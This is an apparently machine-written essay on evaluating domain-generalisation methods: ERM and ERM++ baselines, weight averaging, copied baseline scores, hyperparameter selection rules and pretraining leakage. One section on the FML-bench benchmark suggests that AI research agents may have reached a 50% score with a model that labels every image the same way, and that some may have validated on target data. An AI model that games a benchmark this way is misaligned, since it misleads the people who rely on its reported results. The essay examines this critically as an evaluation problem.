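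Averaging works only if the copies lie close enough together. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and a loss of $(\theta^2-1)^2$. Copies at 0.9 and 1.1 have losses of about 0.04, and their average, at 1, has a loss of 0. Copies at −1 and 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, at 0, has a loss of 1. Copies from one training run usually resemble the first pair. Teterwak and colleagues also trained a separate model on each DomainNet source domain and averaged their weights. This gave 46.1% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for averaging along one run and 44.1% for plain ERM.

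On the five DomainBed datasets of ordinary images, ERM scores 64.2% and ERM++ scores 68.9%. Teterwak and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of ERM++ by adding the parts one at a time to an ERM model that scored 63.7%, and by removing each part from the full recipe.

| Part | Gain when added in this order (points) | Loss when removed from ERM++ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 2.3 | 3.0 |
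| Retraining on all source data | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Classifier warm-up | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Automatic training length | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| AugMix weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Updated batch normalisation | part of the starting point | 0.6 |

Weight averaging contributes most by either measure, although the 3.0 is uncertain because the published scores without weight averaging average 63.9%, while the table gives 65.9%. A misprint in the PACS score, 72.3% instead of 82.3%, would explain the difference.

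The estimated gain of 1.2 points from retraining on all the data is probably too high. Nearly all of it comes from DomainNet, where accuracy falls from 50.8% to 45.8% when the model trains without the held-out data. But a simpler version with weight averaging and none of the later additions scored 46.4% there, also without the held-out data. AugMix weights, warm-up and longer training are unlikely to have made the model worse together. The gain of 0.5 points is more believable.

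The choice of initial weights also tests a hypothesis of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They suggested that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on how well it generalises to new domains. Teterwak and colleagues tried four sets of ResNet-50 weights:

| Initial weights | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights (TorchVision) | 76.1 | 66.6 |
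| AugMix | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| ResNet A1, tuned for ImageNet | 80.4 | 62.3 |
| Meal V2, trained to imitate two larger networks | 80.7 | 68.3 |

ResNet A1 is 4.3 points better than the standard weights on ImageNet and 4.3 points worse on the target domains. The ImageNet score alone is therefore not a sound basis for choosing initial weights. However, choosing them by the last column means tuning on the target domains.

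### Rivals on top of a stronger baseline

Once the baseline is stronger, several methods that improved plain ERM add little. Two of the methods in the next table are new here. MIRO encourages the fine-tuned features to retain information about the pretrained ones. DiWA trains up to 60 models from the same pretrained network and averages their weights. Teterwak and colleagues list these scores:

| Added method | On ERM (%) | Gain (points) | On ERM++ (%) | Gain (points) |
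|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 64.2 → 66.9 | 2.7 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 0.3 |
| MIRO | 64.2 → 65.9 | 1.7 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 0.5 |
| DiWA | 64.2 → 68.0 | 3.8 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 0.4 |

(SWAD needs held-out data to choose its averaging window, so its comparison uses ERM++ without the final retraining.)

The likely reason is that these methods overlap with ERM++. SWAD and DiWA average weights, which ERM++ already does. MIRO keeps the network close to its pretrained features, and so do ERM++'s warm-up and averaging, because the average counts early copies of the weights as much as late ones. A method that works differently might keep more of its gain when combined with ERM++.

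ERM++'s lead over these methods is less certain than it looks from the headline scores. Adding MIRO and SWAD to plain ERM gives 68.1%, and DiWA reaches 68.0%. ERM++ reaches 68.9%, but only 67.6% when it starts from the standard initial weights, slightly below both. It also trains on the held-out source data, which SWAD has to keep for validation. Teterwak and colleagues have shown that simple changes can match more elaborate methods, but not that ERM++ would score highest if all the methods used the same initial weights and training data.

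ERM++'s compute advantage over MIRO also depends on which version is trained. With DomainBed's usual number of steps, ERM++ scores 68.4% using half the training compute of MIRO and one fifteenth that of DiWA. The full version scores 68.9% but can use up to four times as much compute as the short one, or up to twice as much as MIRO.

ERM++ improved little on plain ERM in Napoli and Borin's tests on smartphone motion data, so a strengthened baseline for a new kind of data may need different components.

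### When the pretrained weights change too

Teterwak and colleagues report their largest gain for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. On the same five datasets, plain ERM scores 61.1% and ERM++ 78.6%. Unlike the ResNet recipe, this one trains only the attention layers, which relate the patches, and the classifier. Restricting training to the attention layers accounts for 1.6 points of the gain. The recipe also uses a different optimiser and omits the longer step limit.

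The initial weights matter far more. With the same kind of transformer, ERM++ scores:

- 65.3% from ImageNet weights
- 67.5% from weights trained on a larger version of ImageNet
- 76.9% from CLIP weights
- 78.6% from DINOv2 weights

The 78.6% therefore includes the benefit of DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The results table lists plain ERM's backbone but not its initial weights. If plain ERM started from CLIP's weights, the recipe's gain from the same starting point is 15.8 points. If it started from weights trained on the smaller ImageNet set, the gain is 4.2 points. The full 17.5-point gain measures the recipe alone only if plain ERM also started from DINOv2.

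The choice of weights also affects the comparison with the strongest rivals. CAR-FT and UniDG, which start from CLIP, score 78.5% and 78.6%, so ERM++ appears to match them. From CLIP weights it trails both by more than 1.5 points. Teterwak and colleagues object, reasonably, that CAR-FT also uses CLIP's text encoder and that UniDG updates the model with target data. But those objections don't make the DINOv2 score a like-for-like comparison. (Large pretraining collections may also contain images from the target domains, which raises a separate problem of leakage.)

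The 61.1% is a weak baseline whatever weights the model started from. It is three points below ERM's score with the older ResNet-50, so a rival that beats it may have done so only by avoiding a problem in fine-tuning a transformer with ERM.

### Where ERM ends

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether ERM++ is still ERM. On a broad definition, any procedure that trains the network on the average loss counts. Teterwak and colleagues take this view, and it suits a study of whether a new loss function is worth having. On a narrow definition, ERM returns the model with the lowest average training loss, and anything else added to cope with distribution shift is a specialised method. SWAD would be a specialised method on this definition, because its inventors designed it for new domains and an averaged model may have a higher training loss than the last copy in the average.

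The additions differ in ways that matter more than the name:

| Addition | What happens to the average loss | Labels needed beyond the class | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better initial weights or longer training | unchanged | none | 1 |
| Weight averaging | unchanged in training | none | 1 |
| Averaging the predictions of $k$ models | unchanged in training | none | $k$ |
| Equal batches from each domain | each domain gets equal weight | domain | 1 |
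| Equal sampling of groups | each group gets equal weight | group | 1 |
| Blending images across domains | computed on blended images | domain | 1 |

There is a good case for including weight averaging in a baseline, because it needs no extra labels and adds no computation at prediction time. An ensemble needs no extra labels either, but we learn little about the training objective by comparing ten models with one. Lv and colleagues also found that the members have to differ for an ensemble to help. Combining the best checkpoints of several runs with the same ResNet-101 set-up gave almost no improvement, while combining runs with different augmentation and data splits did help.

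Group balancing is harder to call ERM because, in Waterbirds, it requires someone to label the background of every training image. If it is counted as ERM, Group DRO improves worst-group accuracy there by 3 points instead of 28. Both comparisons are useful. The 3-point difference shows what Group DRO adds for someone who already has group labels, and the 28-point difference shows what someone could gain by collecting and using them.

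The broad definition also has a problem, since if every successful addition that leaves the loss unchanged becomes part of ERM, no such addition can ever beat ERM. The narrow definition has the opposite problem: it allows a new method to get credit for beating a baseline that no careful practitioner would use. Researchers can avoid choosing between the definitions by reporting both a plain and a strengthened baseline and describing each in full.

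### Baseline scores copied from older papers

Many papers copy the baseline's score from an earlier table instead of training the baseline. ERM scores 40.9% on DomainNet in DomainBed, but 44.0% in the tables of both Teterwak and colleagues and *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Neither later paper explains the difference, though longer training is a plausible guess. The gap of 3.1 points is larger than many claimed improvements. For example, Wei and colleagues' method scores 47.5% on DomainNet, half a point above the best earlier method they list.

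Combining old and new results in one table can also change how good a method looks, even if nobody has rerun it. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, CORAL's scores on all five datasets are identical to DomainBed's, while ERM's come from a later run. The new ERM scores alone shrink CORAL's average lead over ERM from 1.3 points in DomainBed to less than half a point.

The practice continues in 2026. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, propose RC-Align, which pulls examples of the same class together across domains and simulates transfer to a left-out source domain. It averages 73.0% on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, against 68.9% for ERM. They say they tuned every method, including the baselines, by random search. But in their detailed results they attribute the ERM scores to DomainBed,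 and all four dataset averages match DomainBed's exactly.

The same problem affects their ablation on VLCS. It starts from ERM, with an average of 77.5% and 64.3% on the worst domain, which are again DomainBed's published scores. Adding the alignment loss raises the average to 79.6%. Yeom and colleagues attribute this gain to the loss, but if the ERM scores were copied, the gain also includes the effect of any difference in batch size, augmentation or code between the two studies.

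On these four datasets, a newer ERM row would change little, because the later scores average 69.2%. The choice of baseline matters more:

| Method, ResNet-50 | Mean on the four datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed | 68.9 |
| ERM, later run | 69.2 |
| SWAD | 72.0 |
| ERM++ from standard weights | 72.3 |
| RC-Align | 73.0 |
| ERM++ from AugMix weights | 73.4 |

RC-Align beats plain ERM by 4.1 points, but it beats ERM++ initialised from standard ImageNet weights by only 0.7, and ERM++ initialised from AugMix weights scores higher than RC-Align. Yeom and colleagues include SWAD in their comparison but leave out ERM++ and DomainNet. This doesn't show that RC-Align fails. It might well improve with weight averaging and better initial weights, but we can't tell from its published results.

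### Two baselines under one budget

A fair experiment trains ERM and the specialised method twice each, once in plain form and once with the same additions. Teterwak and colleagues' comparison comes close to this design for CORAL, with SWAD as the addition:

| | Plain (%) | With SWAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 67.3 |

Comparing CORAL plus SWAD with plain ERM gives a gain of 3.1 points, but the gain is only 0.4 points when both methods use SWAD. The plain CORAL score still comes from DomainBed, so a proper version of the table would need new runs for all four cells.

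Papers sometimes include the missing comparison without highlighting it. On Office-Home, Wei and colleagues compare their method's 73.5% with 67.6% for ERM, a lead of 5.9 points. In their ablation, the version with none of the new components scores 70.6%, and its accuracy on each of the four domains is identical to that of SWAD, a weight-averaging method. Their code also builds on SWAD, so about half of the lead apparently comes from weight averaging.

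The same rule applies to everything else that isn't part of the claim. If researchers retrain ERM on the held-out source data, they should retrain the rival on those data too. If the rival needs them for another purpose, the researchers should also run ERM without them. If the new method uses stronger augmentation, ERM should use it too, but if ERM does better without it, the researchers should train the new method without it as well.

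Equal compute means that each method gets the same total compute for search and final training, and methods can differ greatly in how much they use per run. RC-Align takes 1.45 times as long to train as ERM, so 20 trials of RC-Align take as long as 29 trials of ERM. The compute for DiWA's 60 runs would cover 60 runs of ERM. If ERM's search has already levelled off, the extra runs may not improve the result, and the researcher can use that compute for longer training or an ensemble. Researchers should also report the compute needed at prediction time, because running ten networks may be practical in a hospital but not on a phone.

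The researcher should settle the strengthened recipe before looking at target accuracy, and then read the two leads together. A lead in both columns is good evidence that the method adds something of its own. If the lead disappears once both sides have the additions, the method probably duplicates one of them, and a practitioner can choose whichever uses fewer resources. A lead that appears only with the additions may be a real interaction, of the kind Napoli and Borin found on motion data, but it needs a second experiment on data not used to find it.

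## Choosing hyperparameters without the target domain

After choosing the baseline and its additions, the researcher still has to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the weight decay or the strength of a penalty. In ordinary supervised learning, we try several values and keep the model that does best on held-out examples from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation, we have no such examples. Any rule for choosing between configurations (complete sets of hyperparameter values) therefore has to use a stand-in for the target domain, and every stand-in involves an assumption about how the target differs from the sources.

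Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat model selection as part of the learning problem. The same method can learn very different predictors depending on its hyperparameters, as IRM can when its penalty weight is 10,000 instead of 1.

A selection rule only needs to rank the best configurations correctly, not predict their target accuracy. This is easiest when target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy. But the datasets where a specialised method has the most room to beat ERM often lack this relationship, so source accuracy is a poor guide to tuning it.

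### Three rules on four domains

Suppose a dataset has domains A, B, C and D, and D is the target. DomainBed splits each domain 80/20 into a large part and a small part, which we call A1 and A2 for domain A, B1 and B2 for domain B, and so on.

Pooled source validation works as follows:

1. For each configuration, train one model on A1, B1 and C1.
2. Measure its accuracy on A2, B2 and C2 together.
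3. Keep the model with the highest accuracy.

The assumption is that target examples resemble source examples.

Leave-one-source-out validation imitates the move to a new domain:

1. For each configuration, train three models, one on B1 and C1, one on A1 and C1, and one on A1 and B1.
2. Test each model on the source domain it didn't see, and average the three accuracies.
3. Retrain the configuration with the highest average on all three sources.

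This assumes that all four domains come from one population of domains, so that the shift from two source domains to the third is representative of the shift to D.

Oracle selection trains the same models as pooled source validation but keeps the one with the highest accuracy on D2. It needs no assumption about the shift, because it uses labels from the target. DomainBed allows only one evaluation on the target per configuration, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of target examples instead, but the results varied too much.

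Whichever rule made the choice, the published score is the accuracy on D1. With 20 configurations, the rules need these numbers of models:

| Rule | Models per configuration | Models for target D | Models for all four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Leave-one-source-out validation | 3 | 60, plus 1 retrained | 244 |
| Oracle selection | 1 | 20 | 80 |

With $K$ configurations and $S$ sources, the pooled rule requires $K$ models per target and the leave-one-source-out rule requires $KS+1$. For DomainNet, which has five sources per target, 20 configurations require 20 models under the first rule and 101 under the second. A researcher who tries the same configurations for every target can halve the number of models trained with a source left out, because each one serves two targets. With four domains A, B, C and D, for example, a model trained on A and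 B can be validated on C when D is the target, and on D when C is the target.

Another rule, mentioned by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is to choose configurations by the method's own loss, including its penalty. This rule is unsuitable for choosing the penalty weight, because the lowest achievable value of "loss plus $\lambda$ times penalty" never falls as $\lambda$ grows. It would therefore tend to select the smallest weight tried. One can also tune hyperparameters on a separate dataset with several domains and reuse the values, which assumes that the two datasets have similar shifts.

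### ERM under each rule

The table gives ERM's accuracy in DomainBed, in per cent.

| Dataset | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-source-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
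| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Mean | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

Oracle selection beats pooled source validation by 2.1 points on average (2.3 in the paper's text). Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita account for nine tenths of that difference, and the mean gain on the other five datasets is only 0.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the average difference as a sign that better selection rules could help, but on those five datasets even a rule that matched the oracle would barely change ERM's score.

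Leave-one-source-out validation does worst, even though it seems to imitate the real task most closely. Most of its deficit comes from Colored MNIST. Suppose the target is the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The sources then have agreement rates of 80% and 10%, and the method trains one model on each and validates it on the other. The model trained on the first source predicts the label that matches the colour, so it is right only 10% of the time on the second. The model trained on the second predicts the opposite label, so it is right 20% of the time on the first. Their average accuracy is 15%, so a model that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%.

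The rule therefore favours configurations or early checkpoints that have learned almost nothing. ERM's accuracy on the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label was 50.0% and 50.1%, which is what such models would score. Under pooled source validation it was about 72%.

This failure is weak evidence about datasets with more domains. When Colored MNIST is excluded, leave-one-source-out validation trails the pooled rule by 1.5 points. Part of that gap may arise because the trial models train on one fewer source than the final model.

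### IRM against ERM on Colored MNIST

The same dataset shows how much a comparison between methods can depend on the rule.

| Rule | ERM, mean of three targets (%) | IRM, mean of three targets (%) | ERM, reversed target (%) | IRM, reversed target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 51.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Leave-one-source-out validation | 36.7 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Oracle selection | 57.8 | 67.7 | 28.7 | 58.5 |

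IRM beats ERM under all three rules, but its lead grows from a negligible 0.5 points under the pooled rule to 9.9 under oracle selection. Nearly all of that larger lead comes from the target domain where the link between colour and label reverses. The best of the fourteen methods also depends on the rule. It is ARM under the pooled rule, DANN under leave-one-source-out validation and IRM under oracle selection.

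The pooled rule and the oracle chose from the same 20 trained models in each search. Models that resisted the reversal were therefore available, but source validation rejected them because colour is the better clue in the sources. The search range was also wide enough. In the idealised calculation above, IRM favours shape over colour when its penalty weight exceeds about 62. DomainBed draws that weight log-uniformly between 0.1 and 100,000, so 53% of draws are large enough.

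On Colored MNIST, IRM's penalty can produce a better model than ERM does, but accuracy on the pooled sources doesn't identify that model. A practitioner who used pooled source validation would have ended up with about 10% accuracy on the reversed target with either method. Leave-one-source-out validation raised IRM's accuracy there to 23.1% (standard error 10.7 points), still far below guessing. Even the oracle's choice, at 58.5%, is closer to guessing than to the 75% that shape alone allows.

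If a paper tuned its own method on the target domain (oracle selection) but copied ERM's score from the table for pooled source validation, almost any method would appear to beat ERM. With oracle selection, all thirteen specialised methods average at least 66.9% over the seven datasets, compared with 66.6% for ERM with pooled source validation. When ERM also gets oracle selection, only CORAL and Mixup still beat it, by 0.5 and 0.3 points.

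Oracle selection does not always give the highest score. On DomainNet, IRM scored 33.9% with pooled source validation and 28.0% with oracle selection. Oracle selection's restriction to the final checkpoint may explain part of the gap, although both figures have standard errors of several points.

### A rule frozen before its test

Adding information about how the sources differ might improve on the pooled rule. Zaveri (2026) tested this idea in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* and was unusually careful to limit what the target results could influence.

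A preliminary experiment on PACS and a set of product reviews compared pooled source validation with a score that averaged the mean and the minimum accuracy over left-out sources. With the new score, target accuracy was 0.12 points lower on PACS, though the interval included both gains and losses, and 0.34 points lower on the reviews, with losses in nine of ten repetitions.

The main study kept the candidates fixed. For every target, each rule chose from the same 64 configurations, all trained with an ordinary classification loss. On VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 and used the results to design a new rule:

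1. Rank the configurations by pooled source validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of these, leave out every source in turn and record the accuracy on it.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across sources.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean favours configurations whose accuracy varies little across sources. Accuracies of 80%, 72% and 64% on three left-out sources have a mean of 72% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which gives a score of 65.5. Accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68% give 68.2, so the second configuration scores higher despite its lower mean. The study averaged these scores over three training seeds.

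Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two new datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains synthetic images of car rear seats, and its domains are ten car models. Together with Terra Incognita's four domains, they gave 14 targets. For each target, Zaveri compared five training runs using the hyperparameters chosen by the new rule with five using those chosen by the pooled rule. The measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies.

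| Dataset | Targets | Mean gain over the pooled rule (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960) | 5 | 9 |

The new rule's choice scored better on the left-out sources for all 14 targets, but it had higher target accuracy for only five. A few targets also dominate the averages. One camera location gained 2.7 points and one car model lost 4.3. If we weight the 14 targets equally, instead of the two datasets, the gain of 0.10 becomes a loss of 0.05. Zaveri had chosen equal weighting of the datasets as the primary measure, so the published gain of 0.10 is the right figure to quote, but it is not evidence that the new rule is better or worse.

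One of the two rules may still be better than the other, because the interval includes a gain of 0.9 points, which is as large as CORAL's average lead over ERM in DomainBed under pooled source validation. Leave-one-source-out information may also still be useful, since the study tested only one rule based on it, on two new datasets. The networks were ResNet-18s with most layers frozen, each trained for only 200 steps. Their balanced accuracy on Terra Incognita was between 20% and 31%, so fully trained networks could rank differently. Every candidate used the same ordinary loss, so the study provides no evidence about which rule would suit IRM or CORAL.

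The development data suggest that an improvement was hard to find because pooled source validation already avoided most of the poor configurations. On those eight targets, the configuration it selected was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, compared with 2.1 points for selection by the mean over left-out sources. The pools did contain poor configurations, as the best one beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points.

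Shortening the shortlist to the top eight configurations gave results 0.37 points worse than the pooled rule on average, when Zaveri later computed them on all four datasets. The change had looked like an obvious repair because the frozen rule won five times and lost three when it picked a configuration that the pooled rule ranked second to eighth, but lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth to sixteenth. Redesigning the selection rule after seeing such results is a source of overfitting in addition to selecting a configuration, and it can occur even when every individual run is blind to its target.

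### Equal trials and equal compute

DomainBed gives every method the same 20 random trials, which favours methods with few hyperparameters. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each hyperparameter's range is good enough, that the hyperparameters don't interact, and that a trial succeeds only if every value is in the good half. ERM has four hyperparameters, so one trial in 16 succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in 20 trials is 72%. IRM adds two more, the penalty weight and the number of steps before the penalty starts, so one trial in 64 succeeds and the chance falls to 27%. IRM would need 82 trials to match ERM's 72%. With fourteen hyperparameters, roughly DANN's number, the chance in 20 trials would be about 0.1%.

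This exaggerates the handicap, because some hyperparameters hardly matter in practice and including them does little harm to random search. But it shows that a tie with ERM after 20 trials can mean different things for different methods.

More trials also make access to the target domain more valuable. The 100-trial search for ERM on PACS left accuracy almost unchanged under pooled source validation, but raised it from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection and from 83.0% to 84.4% under leave-one-source-out validation. Neither gain is certain, because the uncertainty on individual domains was often close to a point. But we should expect oracle selection to benefit from extra trials, even if they are no better on average, because it picks the configuration with the highest target accuracy. For example, if target accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the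 best of 20 configurations is on average 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 5.0 points above it.

Methods given the same number of trials can also use very different amounts of compute. Zaveri's frozen rule needed 2,688 model fits for the pooled scores on the 14 targets and another 4,896 for the left-out sources. Without the shortlist, scoring all 64 configurations on left-out sources would have taken four times as many extra fits. With the same total number of fits, the pooled rule could have tried 112 configurations per target on Terra Incognita and 208 on SVIRO, instead of 64, but the study didn't include that comparison.

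No tuning budget is neutral between methods. Equal compute lets a method that needs less compute per fit try more configurations, while equal coverage of the search space gives a complicated method more compute. Equal compute is usually the more relevant test for a practitioner, because the compute needed to use a method includes the compute needed to tune it. To find out whether an idea can work at all, it makes more sense to keep searching until each method's source validation score stops improving, and then to report how many fits each one took.

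DomainBed tunes shared hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, separately for each method, because a method with a strong penalty may need a different learning rate from ERM. Reusing ERM's learning rate for the other methods would save compute, but it would favour ERM.

### AI agents that try to beat ERM

The same problem arises when research is done by an AI agent, a language model that edits code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose its next edit. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents eight machine learning problems, one of which was to improve on ERM on Colored MNIST. Whether that comparison with ERM is fair depends partly on whether the agents could see target scores.

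In the February 2026 version, each agent had three rounds of up to 100 steps. The published result was the best score on the held-out test set over all steps and rounds, so the benchmark itself used oracle selection, regardless of what the agents saw.

On Colored MNIST, ERM had an accuracy of 22.5%. The best result was 50.36%, which two agents running on different language models both reached. The dataset has two classes, so a model that gives every image the same label scores about 50%, and the identical figures suggest that both agents may have arrived at such a model. It would more than double ERM's accuracy without having learned anything about digits, and any check on source data would have exposed it.

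A later version, from May 2026, has 18 tasks and a stricter procedure. Zou and colleagues show the agents only validation scores. After 100 steps, the framework evaluates the code with the best validation score once on an unseen test set. This prevents selection on the test examples, but it rules out oracle selection only if the validation examples come from the source domains, because oracle selection in DomainBed also uses one part of the target domain to choose and another to report accuracy.

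The baseline gives a reason for doubt, because ERM scores 28.7% on the Colored MNIST task, exactly the accuracy DomainBed reports for ERM on the reversed domain with oracle selection. With pooled source validation, DomainBed reports 10.0%. The match could be a coincidence, but validation on the target domain would produce the same result. The Office-Home baseline is also puzzling. ERM with a ResNet-50 scores 86.3%, compared with 66.5% in DomainBed, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

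If the validation examples do come from the target domain, an agent's 100-step search is a stronger form of oracle selection than DomainBed's 20 random trials, because each edit can build on feedback from earlier ones. The best agent on Colored MNIST improved on ERM by an average of 24.5 points, to about 53%. The three rounds varied so much that at least one must have exceeded 60%, so some of the agents' code did better than guessing. Agents can also read in the task description that the shift is due to a spurious correlation, which is a strong hint to remove the colour. These gains should be reported as oracle results until it is clear which domain supplies the validation examples.

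### What to fix beforehand and what to disclose

A human researcher who looks at target accuracy, changes the method and runs it again is doing the same thing as such an agent, only more slowly. The best protection is to write down the following before anyone sees a target score:

- The selection rule, including how it breaks ties and whether it also chooses the training checkpoint. For a dataset with only two sources, leave-one-source-out validation is a poor choice, because its trial models each learn from a single domain.
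- The range and distribution of every hyperparameter, for ERM as well as for the specialised method.
- The budget, in model fits or hours of compute as well as in trials.
- The datasets for developing the method and the separate ones for testing it.

Pooled source validation is a reasonable default because it takes little compute and neither DomainBed nor Zaveri's study found a source-based rule that reliably beats it. But if a method is meant to ignore a feature that is useful in the sources, this rule will tend to reject the models that do so. The researcher then needs a different rule and a reason to believe its assumption, such as evidence that one source hospital rarely uses the chest tubes that indicate the diagnosis elsewhere.

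The published paper should also contain some things that are only known afterwards:

- The configurations the rule selected, so that readers can see whether the search nearly turned the penalty off.
- The number of times anyone looked at target accuracy, and any changes to the method that followed.
- Any oracle results, clearly labelled and next to an ERM that had the same access to the target. If the dataset has several target domains, tuning on some and testing on others limits the leak.
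- The search ranges as the code ran them. DomainBed's own paper shows how easily these go wrong. Its table of hyperparameters gives a range of 0.1 to 10 for Group DRO's step size, its code example gives 0.001 to 0.1, and the default of 0.01 lies only in the second range.

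## Checking what pretraining has already taught the model

The selection rules above keep target data out of the researcher's training and tuning, but the backbone's pretraining data may already have included the target domain. A set of hundreds of millions of web images contains many sketches, cartoons and paintings. If a researcher fine-tunes a network pretrained on such a set with ERM on photographs, and it then scores well on sketches, the score may mostly reflect how much the network retained from pretraining.

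The pretraining data can contain copies of the test images (sample contamination) or different images from the same domain (domain contamination). Pretraining can also teach the target's classes. For example, a network may have learned to label photographs of dogs, and the target may contain more of them.

### Training the last layer or the whole network

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for such leakage in the usual ImageNet weights. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM using linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and updates only the last layer, and using fine-tuning, which updates every layer. If the network learns features from the source domains that help on the target domain, fine-tuning should perform better there.

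The table orders seven target domains by their Fréchet inception distance (FID) from ImageNet. FID compares the feature distributions of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar.

| Target domain | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
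| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Training the whole network lowers accuracy on the three domains closest to ImageNet and raises it by 31 points on the most distant domain. Yu and colleagues also froze one, two or three of the network's four blocks. On four targets that were mostly photographs, accuracy rose as they froze more blocks.

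This is good evidence that ERM's score on Office-Home depends more on ImageNet than on the source domains. It is weaker evidence of leakage in the strict sense, where pretraining included data like the target. Fine-tuning can damage features that already suit the target, and those features may suit it only because they are good in general.

Yu and colleagues then tried self-supervised weights, which are learned without labels. MoCo-v2, for example, trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. With MoCo-v2 weights, linear probing scored 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning scored 57.3%, so the advantage of linear probing disappeared. The advantage remained when they changed the architecture but still used supervised weights.

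They conclude that self-supervised weights leak less. But these networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, only without the labels. Linear probing may also do badly only because a single layer can't easily separate the classes using self-supervised features. SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, scored only 7.5% with linear probing but 53.8% with fine-tuning.

### Rankings with other initial weights

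Their first recommendation is to compare methods starting from self-supervised or random weights. They reran ERM and nine specialised methods this way. The table gives ERM's average accuracy and each method's lead over it in points. The first three columns show averages over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++. The last column covers only DomainNet and NICO++, because the other three datasets are too small for training from random weights.

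| Method | Supervised, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, transformer | Random weights, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (%) | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 41.2 |
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +5.4 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Group DRO | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
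| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 | −0.4 |

(Fishr matches the variance of the gradients across domains. SagNet's MoCo-v2 figure uses the detailed Office-Home results, which average 61.2%. The published leaderboard has 59.2%, apparently a misprint.)

Yu and colleagues stress how much the rankings change. RSC moves from seventh to second with both kinds of self-supervised weights, while Fishr and SagNet no longer beat ERM. Some of these changes mean little, since with MoCo-v3 the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of one another. MMD rises five places with MoCo-v2, but Yu and colleagues had also changed its search range because its training loss did not fall.

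Most scores on the old leaderboard came from DomainBed's published results. Besides different initial weights, the new runs used 10 random trials instead of 20, a different learning-rate schedule, longer training on DomainNet, and two target domains at a time on the larger datasets. These other changes could account for part of any difference in scores.

Yu and colleagues also support self-supervised weights by comparing how ten methods rank when trained from different initial weights. The ranking from random weights has a rank correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from supervised weights, 0.58 with the one from MoCo-v2 and 0.60 with the one from MoCo-v3. The higher correlations for MoCo fit their argument, but none of the three is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.65 with ten methods.

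SWAD's lead over ERM is the most consistent result in the table. It is at least two points in all four columns, so SWAD's benefit does not depend on one set of weights. CORAL's benefit does seem to depend on the weights, since it beats ERM by more than a point with supervised and MoCo-v2 weights but by only 0.1 points with MoCo-v3, and it trails ERM with random weights. Yu and colleagues say that SWAD ranks first in every leaderboard, including those from random weights, but in their detailed results on NICO++, Mixup scores 58.8%, SWAD 55.3% and ERM 49.1%.

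### One model for several targets

Their second recommendation is to test each trained model on several target domains to limit oracle selection. This can happen even under DomainBed's rules if someone narrows the search range after seeing target results.

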